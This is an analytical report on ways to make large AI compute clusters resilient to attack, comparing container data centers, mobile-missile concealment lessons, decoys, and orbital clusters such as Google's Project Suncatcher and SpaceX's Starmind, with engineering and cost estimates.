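Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, unveiled Project Blackbox in 2006. It fitted about 250 servers into a 20-foot shipping container, with shock absorbers under the racks. The customer still had to provide a 600-amp power line, 60 gallons of cooling water a minute, a chiller and a fast data connection, according to Scientific American's *Data Center in a Box*. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California was the first customer to test one. A crane lifted the 23,340-pound container off its truck and onto a concrete pad, according to Woods's *Computing center in a box*.

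Microsoft later built a 40-foot version for armies, with several thousand processor cores. It can run without any outside connection, and its battery backup travels with it in a separate unit, according to Microsoft's *Azure Modular Datacenter*. It is not meant to be moved routinely. Microsoft's *Modular Datacenter overview* recommends it for "temporary and fixed command posts" and describes this kind of data center as "static". Microsoft's *Deployment overview* lists many jobs for the customer after delivery, including connecting the power, checking the climate control, fire alarms and hardware, and then setting up the network and software separately for each of three pairs of racks.

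Armada, a San Francisco company, makes the largest containers considered here. Its range includes a suitcase-sized unit, a 20-foot container with three racks and a 40-foot one, the Triton, with five, according to Armada's *Galleon. Edge Computing, Redefined*. The liquid-cooled Leviathan is much more powerful, with up to 1.77 MW of computing equipment (Armada, 2026). At Colossus 2's power per chip, that is enough for about 820 Nvidia chips, or 11 NVL72 racks. The Leviathan, launched in July 2025, can be set up in weeks next to energy sources that have no other use for their output, according to *These data centers can ‘plug and play’ into power plants* (Plautz, 2025).

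Armada has delivered far less than it has announced. In November 2026 it and its manufacturing partner, Johnson Controls, finished the first Leviathan at their Dublin factory. The unit was bound for Fossefall, a Norwegian company that has ordered five and expects them all by the end of March 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Armada and Johnson Controls Start Continuous Data Center Production in Dublin* (2026). The five total about 9 MW. The partners want to produce at least 500 MW in 2027, but they have not explained how they measure that capacity.

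| Unit | Computing power | Units for 1 GW | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, 40-foot container | Undisclosed, five racks | Unknown | In use |
| HoME2, two joined 20-foot containers | Up to 1.5 MW | 667 | University design |
| Leviathan | Up to 1.77 MW | 565 | First Dublin-built unit finished |
| Orion | 10 MW, up to 2,880 chips | 100 | Announced in August |

UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes the HoME2 design. Armada's Orion would need the fewest units, but it is hardly mobile because its six modules are designed to go inside existing buildings.

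Military units are usually much smaller. In August 2026 the American software company Palantir introduced a battlefield container with Nvidia's B300 chips and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Udinmwen 2026, *Palantir's new battlefield AI containers carrying Nvidia accelerators*). Anduril, an American weapons maker, is working with Amazon Web Services on mobile data centers for the front line (Novelly 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). The US Army has ordered a field computer with AI chips that weighs 15 to 35 pounds and, according to its maker, replaces stacks of servers that could weigh more than 250 pounds (Daigle 2026, *Tactical edge computers from Atmos win Army’s NGC2 contract*).

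### A gigawatt in containers

The benchmark cluster would need 565 Leviathans. If cooling and other overheads added only 20% to the computers' power use, the low end for data centers on land, the cluster would draw 1.2 GW. Trailer-mounted diesel generators supply about 2 MW each, so the owner would need about 600 of them, plus spares to cover breakdowns.

A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so the cluster would use 7.2 million liters a day. A full tanker truck would have to arrive about every seven minutes throughout the training run. The 11 racks in one Leviathan weigh about 15 tons, while the diesel to run them for two months weighs about 640 tons.

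Gas turbines are more practical. The largest trailer-mounted ones produce about 30 MW, so 40 would be enough, but they need a gas pipeline. Musk's first data center in Memphis used dozens of mobile turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection, but the data center itself did not move. The other option is to plug the containers into the grid, but very few places have a gigawatt of spare capacity, and building a new connection of that size usually takes years.

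Linking the containers is easier if they are close together. Each would need about 125 fiber links, the same as a ship in a moored cluster, or about 70,000 links for all 565 containers. Many of these links could share cables. But 565 containers beside a power station would be as easy to find as an ordinary data center, and perhaps easier to damage, since each has only thin walls. Armada advertises bulletproof exteriors, but these would not stop a drone with a large explosive warhead.

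Spreading the containers over hundreds of forests and warehouses would protect them much better, but it would cut the fast links between them. A single Leviathan holds the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s and would take three and a half years to repeat Grok 4's training, even at the chips' theoretical top speed.

### How long a move would take

Nobody has published a test of moving a large AI cluster, so the time it would take has to be estimated. Armada says it helped an ally's defense organization field a Triton in six days. Six days is optimistic for a cluster, because the figure is the company's own and covers one small container, and a Leviathan takes weeks to set up for the first time. Moving a cluster that quickly would also require a new site that already has power, fiber and concrete pads.

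Saving the state of the model takes minutes. The crew would then have to shut down the chips, disconnect power and fiber, secure the cooling equipment, and load everything with cranes. If each Leviathan fitted on a single truck, the containers and diesel generators would fill 1,165 trucks. Driving 50 meters apart, they would form a convoy nearly 80 km long. At the new site the crew would reverse these steps and test every link, since the drive could have shaken some loose, before restarting the run from its last saved copy.

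The table shows what this would do to a training run that needs 60 days of computing, if each move takes six days.

| Days of training between moves | Moves | Total length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 66 days |
| 14 | 4 | 84 days |
| 7 | 8 | 108 days |
| 3 | 19 | 174 days |
| 1 | 59 | 414 days |

Moving a cluster once or twice is practical and could take it out of range of a threat, as it could for a ship. Staying hidden would require impractically frequent moves. Commercial radar satellites can image the same place several times a day, so even a cluster that moved daily would probably be visible before it left. Moving daily would also make its training run take more than a year.

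Prepared sites would speed up the moves, but each would need a power connection of about 1.2 GW. An attacker could use the substations to list the possible sites in advance, and would then only have to check which one was in use.

### The hunt for mobile missiles

Some countries already protect their most valuable weapons by driving them around. The main evidence that this works comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck-mounted launchers, and the American-led coalition sent large numbers of aircraft to find the launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but the US Air Force's official postwar survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

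The survey concluded that most of the objects the crews had hit were decoys or ordinary vehicles, such as tanker trucks, that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors. Patrolling aircraft were sent toward the site of an Iraqi launch 42 times, but the crews located a target well enough to drop bombs only eight times. According to the Atlantic Council, America's potential adversaries learned that fixed launchers were vulnerable and mobile ones were hard to find.

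The search still had some effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first week and fewer than two a day after that, probably in part because its crews had to spend more time hiding. The same pressure would badly disrupt a training cluster, which loses computing time whenever the threat of a strike forces it to shut down.

Sensors have improved much since 1991. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten concealed launchers. Drones can watch an area for hours, and computers can search drone and satellite images and quickly send a target's location to a weapon. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

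In 2019 Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged this argument in *New Era or New Error?*, which also includes a response from Lieber and Press. A disarming strike is difficult because the attacker has to find nearly every launcher at about the same time, while each owner can respond to better sensors with tunnels, camouflage, jamming and decoys. The Chinese analyst Li Bin judged that American efforts to track China's mobile missiles with radar satellites were uncertain at best. Some scholars think US intelligence had more success in tracking mobile missiles than most people realize, but much of the evidence is secret.

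The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods for finding them as evolving together. The institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that companies like Uber and FedEx predict where customers will need them and send vehicles there in advance. A military could use similar methods to predict where launchers will go and concentrate its sensors there.

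Recent wars give mixed evidence on how well mobility protects a target. Russia fought for nearly two years before it was confirmed to have destroyed one of Ukraine's American-made HIMARS rocket launchers, which fire and drive away within minutes. But in June 2025 Israel said it had disabled about half of Iran's ballistic missile launchers in 12 days. Israeli aircraft and drones could fly over much of Iran by then, while Russian aircraft could not safely patrol behind Ukrainian lines. Mobile targets deep inside the United States or China would be in a position closer to Ukraine's, since an enemy would have to find them mainly with satellites and spies.

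### Why a cluster can't hide like a launcher

A mobile missile launcher can sit in a tunnel for months with its engine off, and it only has to be in the open for a short time before it fires. Once the missile is gone, it does not matter much if the enemy finds the launcher. By contrast, a training cluster has to work continuously for weeks or months, and an attack on the last day can still stop the run.

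A Leviathan running on diesel would burn about 530 liters an hour, as much as 18 heavy trucks on a highway, and release all of that energy as heat in one place. A tanker would have to refuel it every two or three days. Grid power would eliminate the tanker visits and the generator's exhaust, but the container would still have to shed about 2 MW of heat and would be tied to a power line.

A gigawatt cluster would also need 565 containers, while public estimates put Russia's entire force of road-mobile intercontinental missiles at fewer than 200 launchers. Russia can scatter its launchers across thousands of kilometers because each can fire on its own, but the containers would all have to work together in one place.

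A single container is better compared to a small factory. Many factories use 2 MW, so a Leviathan inside an industrial building with an existing grid connection might attract no attention. It would rely on concealment, and moving it would only give someone a chance to notice it. Hiding a container this way could work well for inference.

### Inference, replacement and decoys

Companies are already selling containerized data centers for running models near the front. Armada's announcement of a partnership with Nscale, a British data center developer, describes a network in which large fixed sites provide most of the capacity at lower cost and containers extend it to other places. With a container nearby, a front-line unit could keep using AI when an enemy jams or cuts its connection to a distant data center. Because Palantir chose open-weight models, an enemy that captured the container would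 not obtain a secret model.

Small containers are also easier to bury than a large data center. Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the US military, plans to work with Armada to bury AI computing equipment quickly using Traysar's truck-mounted drilling rig, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Burial would help protect the equipment against drones, but its heat would still have to be removed.

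Containers could also shorten outages like those that followed the 2026 strikes. If a strike destroyed a data center's halls but left its substation working, the owner could park containers next to the substation and connect them in weeks. Matching the 63 MW of Yandex's Kaluga site would take 36 Leviathans, or about six weeks of production if Armada and Johnson Controls reach their 2027 target. Replacing a gigawatt would take two years at that rate. The owner would also need chips, either spares or ones salvaged from the damaged halls. Fossefall, for example, will own the chips inside its Leviathans in Norway.

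Containers would be less useful to the owner of a training run than to a cloud company, because containers could replace part of a damaged training cluster only if they were close enough to share its network.

Decoys cost far less than real container data centers. An empty container costs a few thousand dollars, and 2 MW of electric heaters could imitate the heat of a Leviathan for about $4,000 a day at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The servers and network equipment in a real Leviathan would cost around $46 million, at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. An attacker with a limited number of missiles could easily waste many of them on empty containers, unless spies or hackers could tell which ones held chips.

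Under President Jimmy Carter, the Air Force planned something similar for the MX nuclear missile. It intended to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. President Ronald Reagan canceled the plan in 1981. An owner could move inference containers among sites in the same way, because each site needs only a modest power connection. But convincing decoys for a gigawatt cluster would be expensive even without chips, because each would need a large substation, rows of cooling equipment and enough heat to fool a thermal camera.

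## Google's Project Suncatcher and the engineering of an AI cluster in orbit

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, in Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The project would put the company's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), on satellites that fly in a tight group and exchange data by laser. Unlike a container cluster, which has to stay near a power station, the satellites would make their own electricity from sunlight. Google wants to power more AI without using more land and water, and protection from attack is not one of its stated aims.

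*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Suncatcher's design. According to *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026), only one other proposal had worked-out technical details by May 2026. Starcloud, the American startup behind it, wants to build one giant structure. Google's researchers prefer many small satellites because people or robots would have to assemble a giant structure in orbit, and it would be heavier and harder to steer away from debris.

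### Constant sunlight

Google's satellites would fly about 650 km up and circle the Earth every 98 minutes. Many satellites at that height spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Google avoids this with a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that follows the line between day and night. The plane of the orbit has to turn once a year to keep facing the sun, and the pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator turns it without fuel.

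A solar panel in this orbit produces up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground, according to Google's researchers. Pénot and Balakrishnan put the figure at about five times. The satellites also need hardly any batteries.

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,360 watts per square meter. Google's researchers assume solar cells cover 90% of a panel and convert 22% of the light, which gives about 270 watts per square meter. With 25% more power for cooling and other overhead, the 1 GW benchmark cluster would need 4.6 square km of panels.

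### The size of the radiators

There is no air or water in space to carry away the heat from the chips. A satellite can only shed it as infrared light from a radiator, at a rate given by this formula:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin (Celsius plus 273). ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

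A satellite radiator at 350 K (77°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴, or about 766 watts, per square meter. Shedding 1 MW of heat would take about 1,300 square meters of radiating surface.

A real satellite with 1 MW of computing would need nearly twice that area, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Overheads raise the heat to 1.25 MW. The radiator's view of space is partly blocked, which cuts its output by 15%, and sunlight and heat from the Earth add about 150 watts to each square meter. The radiator would therefore shed a net 500 watts per square meter, so it would have to cover 2,500 square meters, nearly ten tennis courts, and would weigh about 12.5 tons. Elon Musk has predicted satellites that generate 100 kW per ton, which would allow only 10 tons per megawatt for everything on board.

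Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they shed per square meter rises with the fourth power of temperature. The same calculation at 400 K gives an area of about 1,300 square meters. But the temperature of the chips limits how hot the radiator can get, as *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out. Because heat flows only from hot to cold, the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, and each layer of material between them lowers its temperature by a few more degrees.

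Van Berkel (2026) calculates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that radiating 40 kW at 370 K, a temperature that Musk says AI chips are designed for, would need only 38 square meters of surface. Van Berkel, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, thinks cooling 100 kW without pumps also looks plausible. For simplicity, he left out emissivity and absorbed heat, which would raise the area to about 60 square meters. That is still manageable, so heat makes an orbital cluster bigger and heavier but doesn't rule it out. Google's researchers also concluded that "fundamental physics" does not preclude the project as a whole, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

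### Eighty-one satellites in two kilometers

The example formation in Google's paper has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one. Neighbors are 100 to 200 meters apart, much closer than in any existing constellation.

Satellites can fly this close together without constantly firing their engines if they all take exactly the same time to orbit the Earth. Each satellite follows a slightly different ellipse, but all the ellipses are the same length from end to end, and that length determines how long an orbit takes. Seen from the center of the group, the other satellites trace small loops and return to the same places after every orbit. The distances between neighbors grow and shrink along the way.

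The Earth's bulge gradually distorts this pattern. Google's researchers calculate that a small change to the shape of the formation would reduce the drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for a satellite 1 km from the center, and that correcting it would take a modest amount of fuel. Their estimate comes from simulations, and air resistance and other small forces would require further corrections.

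Pénot and Balakrishnan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a much denser arrangement. They tilted the plane of the formation by 60 degrees so that the group turns like a solid disk, with each satellite at a constant distance from the center and from its neighbors. The satellites can then sit in a hexagonal pattern, which wastes less space than Google's square one. The disk fits 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius with the same minimum spacing of 100 meters. If their formula holds for larger groups, 8,000 satellites would need a disk about 4.7 km in radius. Stacking several tilted planes would reduce the radius to about 3.1 km.

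### Why the satellites must fly so close

A laser beam spreads as it travels. A beam sent from a telescope 10 cm wide forms a spot at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 km, so another telescope of the same size catches only 1.6 millionths of a watt from a 5-watt laser. The spot's area grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the power received. Each bit requires a certain number of photons, so the maximum data rate is proportional to the power received. Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, sends about 100 gigabits a second over up to 5,400 km.

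Google's researchers want each link between satellites to carry about 10 terabits a second, a hundred times as much as current links. They plan to use the same kind of optical equipment as data centers on the ground, which sends 24 wavelengths of light through one beam, each carrying 400 gigabits a second. The receiver needs about 240 millionths of a watt of light, 150 times what arrives after 5,000 km, so the satellites have to be within about 300 km of each other.

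Below about 5 km, the beams are also narrow enough for several to fit side by side in the area of one telescope, each carrying its own stream of data. Four fit at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 meters.

Google's researchers have sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap in the laboratory. A link in orbit would also have to stay aimed while both satellites move. Over 5 km, the aim must be accurate to about a millionth of a radian, or 5 mm at the far end. Existing laser terminals achieve that angular accuracy over thousands of kilometers.

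The last column of the table is the time to move two terabytes, one full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters.

| Connection | Capacity (terabits a second) | Distance | Time for two terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink laser | 0.1 | Up to 5,400 km | 160 seconds |
| Google's laboratory link | 0.8 each way | A short gap indoors | 20 seconds |
| Suncatcher, one beam | About 10 (target) | Up to about 300 km | 1.6 seconds |
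| Suncatcher, 16 beams | About 150 (in theory) | 320 meters | 0.1 seconds |
| All the cables of one rack on the ground | 58 | Inside a data center | 0.3 seconds |

The ground figure comes from van Berkel, who assumes 72 cables per rack at 800 gigabits per second each. A Suncatcher satellite could therefore match a rack on the ground if its links worked as planned. But all the satellites working on one model would have to stay within a few kilometers of each other, so they would lose most of the protection of dispersal.

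### Radiation

Fast particles from the sun and deep space slowly wear out the insulating layers inside a chip, and a single particle can flip a bit, which changes a number in the middle of a calculation.

Google's researchers tested both effects by putting a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They estimate that a shielded chip in Suncatcher's orbit would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. In the test, the chip's memory started to behave irregularly only after 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently at any dose up to 15,000 rad, the highest they tried, so wear seems to be a small problem.

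Flipped bits are more serious. The chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rad. That would be about nine errors per chip per year, or one in every three million answers if the chip gives one answer a second. Google's researchers consider this rate "likely acceptable" for inference but say its effect on training needs more study.

Silent errors could have a large effect on synchronous training, because one chip's wrong number can enter the update that all the chips share. The radiation beam also caused memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct. These stopped the test program about once every 44 rad, or 3.4 times per chip per year. If the 465,000 chips of the 1 GW benchmark had the same error rates in orbit, the cluster would have a silent error every eight seconds and a program-stopping error every 20 seconds. On the ground, at the rate of interruptions Meta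 reported for Llama 3, the same cluster would stop about every six and a half minutes.

Nvidia's chips may be more or less sensitive than Google's. Heavier shielding would help, but software that keeps the other chips running when one stops would help more. Without it, a gigawatt training run in orbit would make little progress between interruptions. An 81-satellite formation with about 3,800 chips would be interrupted much less often, by a program-stopping memory error about every 40 minutes.

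### The first satellite

Google launched its first Project Suncatcher test satellite on a SpaceX rocket on October 1, 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). It worked with Planet, an Earth-imaging company, and saved time by fitting its chips into a satellite that Planet had already built, according to TechRadar's *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (2026). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, with about the computing power of one data center server, according to Scripps News. Google hopes to operate it for a year.

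The chips on Project Suncatcher's small satellite can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool off, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). A TPU can give off more than 100,000 watts per square meter, while the radiators can shed only about 300, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*. A chip running at that rate therefore needs more than 300 times its own area in radiators, which the satellite does not have.

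On October 30 Google announced that its Gemma 4 model had run on one of the TPUs aboard its Suncatcher satellite and answered a request for a haiku. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reported that the satellite generates at most 1 kW and can operate only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. The article attributes this limit to the chip's power demands, while Google attributes it to heat. Both may contribute.

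The test showed that one data center chip can survive a launch and work in orbit for a short time. Information Age's report that the haiku confirmed the viability of large-scale AI data centers in space goes much too far. Google had yet to test how the chips cope with heat and radiation in orbit, according to Hindustan Times' *Google's Project Suncatcher satellite sends first AI response from space*. Starcloud had launched an Nvidia H100 a year earlier and trained a small model on it, but using a single chip doesn't test the links between satellites that a cluster needs. The first evidence on those links should come in 2027, when Google plans to launch two satellites and connect them by laser.

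### What a formation could train

Google has said that each satellite in the full design would carry dozens of chips, but not how much power it would have. If each had 100 kW for computing, the 81 satellites would total about 8 MW, slightly more than the Nautilus barge in Stockton. They would need about nine months to repeat Grok 4's training, even at the chips' theoretical top speed. The 367 satellites of the denser disk would need two months. So a single formation could perhaps train a 2025 frontier model, but a 2027 frontier model would need a much larger one.

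Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt cluster in orbit with one on the ground. He treated one satellite as equal to one rack, so the orbital cluster had 8,000 satellites and the ground cluster 8,000 racks. Google does not specify how its satellites would be connected, so he assumed a grid in which each satellite links only to its nearest neighbors, four in a flat grid and six in a three-dimensional one. Data for a distant satellite has to pass through the ones in between.

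He then calculated how much data could cross from one half of the cluster to the other in a second, since an exchange among all the chips has to pass between the halves. Networks on the ground can move 28,800 terabytes a second. With Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers, the three-dimensional grid can move 10 terabytes a second and the flat one 2.25. He concludes that training in orbit would be 100 to 1,000 times slower. He thinks it "not credible" that it could be cost-effective within two to three years, and even ten years seems optimistic to him.

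He assumes that the cluster does 500,000 useful operations for every byte that crosses its middle. With Google's planned links of 10 terabits a second, the three-dimensional grid could therefore sustain 500 exaflops, a quarter of the 2,000 he expects on the ground. The flat grid would reach about one-eighteenth of the ground figure. Both would probably do worse in practice, because the usual methods for sharing results on a grid send the data across the middle more than once.

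The penalty could be smaller for three reasons. The first is that the 500,000 figure depends on how much text the cluster processes between exchanges. Van Berkel uses a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which the cluster on the ground would process in about three milliseconds. Ten times as many tokens would allow ten times as many operations per byte, and the three-dimensional grid with Google's links would no longer be slower on this measure. He says there is a limit to how much text a run can use per step before the model stops learning well, so the penalty depends largely on that limit for a very large model.

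The grid may also be unnecessary. Pénot and Balakrishnan found that their formations have enough unobstructed lines of sight to copy the layered network of switches used in data centers on the ground, where data reaches any rack in a few hops. Some satellites would have to work only as switches, and more of these would be needed if each satellite could aim fewer lasers at once. Van Berkel mentions a similar idea but did not model it.

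Third, some training methods exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, which Google's researchers cite, groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. Van Berkel says there are "no obvious alternatives" to constant exchange. That seems too pessimistic, although nobody has published a frontier training run in orbit or anything close to it.

Doubts about building a gigawatt AI cluster in orbit are justified for the near term. No one has yet demonstrated a 10-terabit-per-second link between two satellites, and such a cluster would need tens of thousands of these links.

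His objections do not apply to inference, which he thinks looks promising because a model can run on a single satellite. For inference that needs more than one, *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital et al., 2026) studies an arrangement in which one satellite reads the user's request and another writes the answer. The first sends its working memory to the second only once per request, so with fast enough links the two can be up to 1,000 km apart. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting all the chips on one long satellite and connecting them with copper wires rather than lasers. The chips would exchange 800 gigabits a second over half a meter.

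### When a satellite fails

Google's researchers describe replacing failed TPUs by hand as "obviously impracticable in space". The simplest solution they propose is to launch spare chips at the start, much as the owner of a seabed cluster would have to install spares.

A failed cooling system leaves little time to react. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of a 25 kg unit that produces 5 kW of heat. Without cooling, it warms by 0.4°C a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Engineers on the ground could not respond that quickly, so the hardware has to cut its power automatically.

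If an entire satellite fails, the 81-satellite formation loses about 1.2% of its chips, and the training run has to restart from its last saved copy. The failed satellite's neighbors also lose a link and have to send their data around it. Google could launch a replacement, which is an advantage of using many small satellites. But a failed satellite that can no longer steer would gradually drift among neighbors 100 to 200 meters away.

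The worst case is a collision with debris. Van Berkel warns that if a piece of space junk hit one satellite, the fragments could hit others and set off a chain of collisions. The close spacing that makes fast links possible would make such an accident more likely to destroy much of the cluster.

### Two hundred dollars a kilogram

Google's researchers think that orbital data centers could start to compete with those on the ground if launches cost $200 per kilogram, which they say could happen by about 2035. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current prices between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram.

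The threshold of $200 per kilogram comes from comparing the cost of launching a power supply with the cost of buying electricity. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg and generates about 28 kW for five years. At that price, launching it costs about $115,000, or a little over $800 per kilowatt per year. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 for the same amount of electricity.

Google's researchers used SpaceX's price history to estimate when the price could fall that far. The price per kilogram has dropped by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX had launched doubled. Getting from $1,800, the price when the Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or around 1,800 flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket. If SpaceX launched about 70% less than that, the price would still fall to about $300.

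The comparison covers only launch and electricity, not the cost of building the satellites. The chips would cost about the same in orbit as on the ground. The comparison is also based on the weight of an internet satellite, but a satellite full of AI chips may need larger radiators for the same power. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told WXXI News that repairs and upkeep would be 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex in orbit. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, expects it to take more than five years for computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground.

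A government that wanted protection might not wait for that. At Starlink's weight per kilowatt and today's prices, launching the benchmark cluster would cost roughly $40 billion to $75 billion, at least as much as building a gigawatt data center on land.

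## SpaceX's Starmind and the prospect of gigawatts in orbit

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has permission to launch a million satellites, a constellation it calls Starmind, while Google's next step in orbit is two. If SpaceX ever finished Starmind, it would supply about 175 GW of computing, more than a hundred times as much as Colossus 2. The first satellite is due to launch in 2027. SpaceX and its chip supplier, Nvidia, describe the system mostly as a way to run finished models, and the orbits SpaceX has chosen would make training across many satellites very slow.

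### From application to license

SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, on January 30, 2026. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes the application, which describes the system as a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power. The agency later asked for more detail, and SpaceX (2026) replied on May 29 with a list of six groups of orbits. The last column below shows the average gap between neighboring satellites, calculated from the number of satellites in each ring around the Earth.

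| Altitude | Orbit | Most satellites | Gap between neighbors in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 to 568 km | Tilted about 30° to the equator | 99,900 | 131 km |
| 565 to 585 km | Sun-synchronous | 99,980 | 8.7 km |
| 686 to 718 km | Tilted 30° | 249,750 | 133 km |
| 707 to 744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,860 | 8 km |
| 946 to 978 km | Tilted 30° | 249,750 | 138 km |
| 967 to 1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,880 | 8 km |

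These maximums add up to about 1.2 million, so SpaceX could not fill every group under a limit of one million. Half of the places are in orbits tilted 30°, which pass through the Earth's shadow, so only the sun-synchronous half would get the nearly constant sunlight that SpaceX advertises.

The FCC approved the constellation on November 25. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the conditions. The satellites must communicate mainly by laser, with radio only as a backup and in emergencies. SpaceX must have one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. These deadlines are generous, since the FCC normally gives an operator six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it.

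The license is weak evidence that SpaceX will build anything close to a million satellites. *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026), a Reuters report carried by HeadTopics, notes that operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they intend to launch, to keep their options open. SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites and now has just over 11,000 in space. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit today.

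The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reported that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject the application, with concerns that included collisions and the disposal of old satellites. SpaceX's answer is strongest for the lowest orbits. Its letter to the FCC calculated that a satellite that died below 600 km would fall out of orbit within two years, with a 0.03% to 0.07% chance of hitting a large object on the way. The two groups in those orbits have room for nearly 200,000 satellites, so if 1% of them died, there would be about one collision. SpaceX counted only the body and radiator of each satellite, 100 of its 800 square meters, because it expects the thin solar panels to break into negligible pieces.

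SpaceX has yet to supply the same figures for satellites above 600 km, where five-sixths of the places are and where dead satellites stay in orbit much longer. It also wants permission to leave some of those satellites in higher orbits, or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC put off that decision.

### One rack per satellite

Musk presented the first model, AI1, in June, three days before SpaceX priced its initial public offering. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) called the presentation as much a pitch to investors as a technical plan. The satellite was to be 70 meters across, and its computers were to draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, about as much as one Nvidia rack on the ground.

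The design has since grown. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* gives each satellite an average power of up to 175 kW and about 72 Nvidia chips. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives a peak of 250 kW and a width of 70 to 75 meters.

The solar panels seem feasible. The satellite in the May letter has 700 square meters of area apart from its body and radiator. At the 270 watts per square meter that Google's researchers assume, panels of that size would produce 189 kW, enough for the June design. A 250 kW satellite would need about 930 square meters, or more efficient solar cells.

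SpaceX has not confirmed the weight of the larger, 250 kW version. Its letter gives 3,000 kg per satellite, but the company claims 70 kW per ton on the project's web page, *Starmind*, which would make the 150 kW model only 2.1 tons. The larger satellite would weigh roughly 3.6 tons at 70 kW per ton, or 4.4 tons if the 3,000 kg grew in line with average power. The estimates below use 4 tons.

Nvidia unveiled the computer for these satellites, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1. It has 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and 36 ordinary processors, as many as a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack on the ground, but takes up a third of the space. It weighs about half a ton and has no internal cables that could shake loose during launch. According to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026), it can also recover from glitches caused by charged particles. This would help with the errors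 that stopped Google's chip in the proton beam, but it's less clear how often Kyber Galaxy would make errors that go undetected.

### How hot the radiators would run

The June design of AI1 has 110 square meters of radiator. Szondy describes the radiator as double-sided, so it may shed heat from 220 square meters, unless the 110 already counts both sides. The radiator formula gives its temperature in either case, assuming an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat from the Sun or the Earth.

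| Heat from the computers | 110 square meters of surface | 220 square meters of surface |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June average) | 109°C | 48°C |
| 150 kW (June peak) | 131°C | 67°C |
| 175 kW (current average) | 147°C | 80°C |
| 250 kW (current peak) | 186°C | 113°C |

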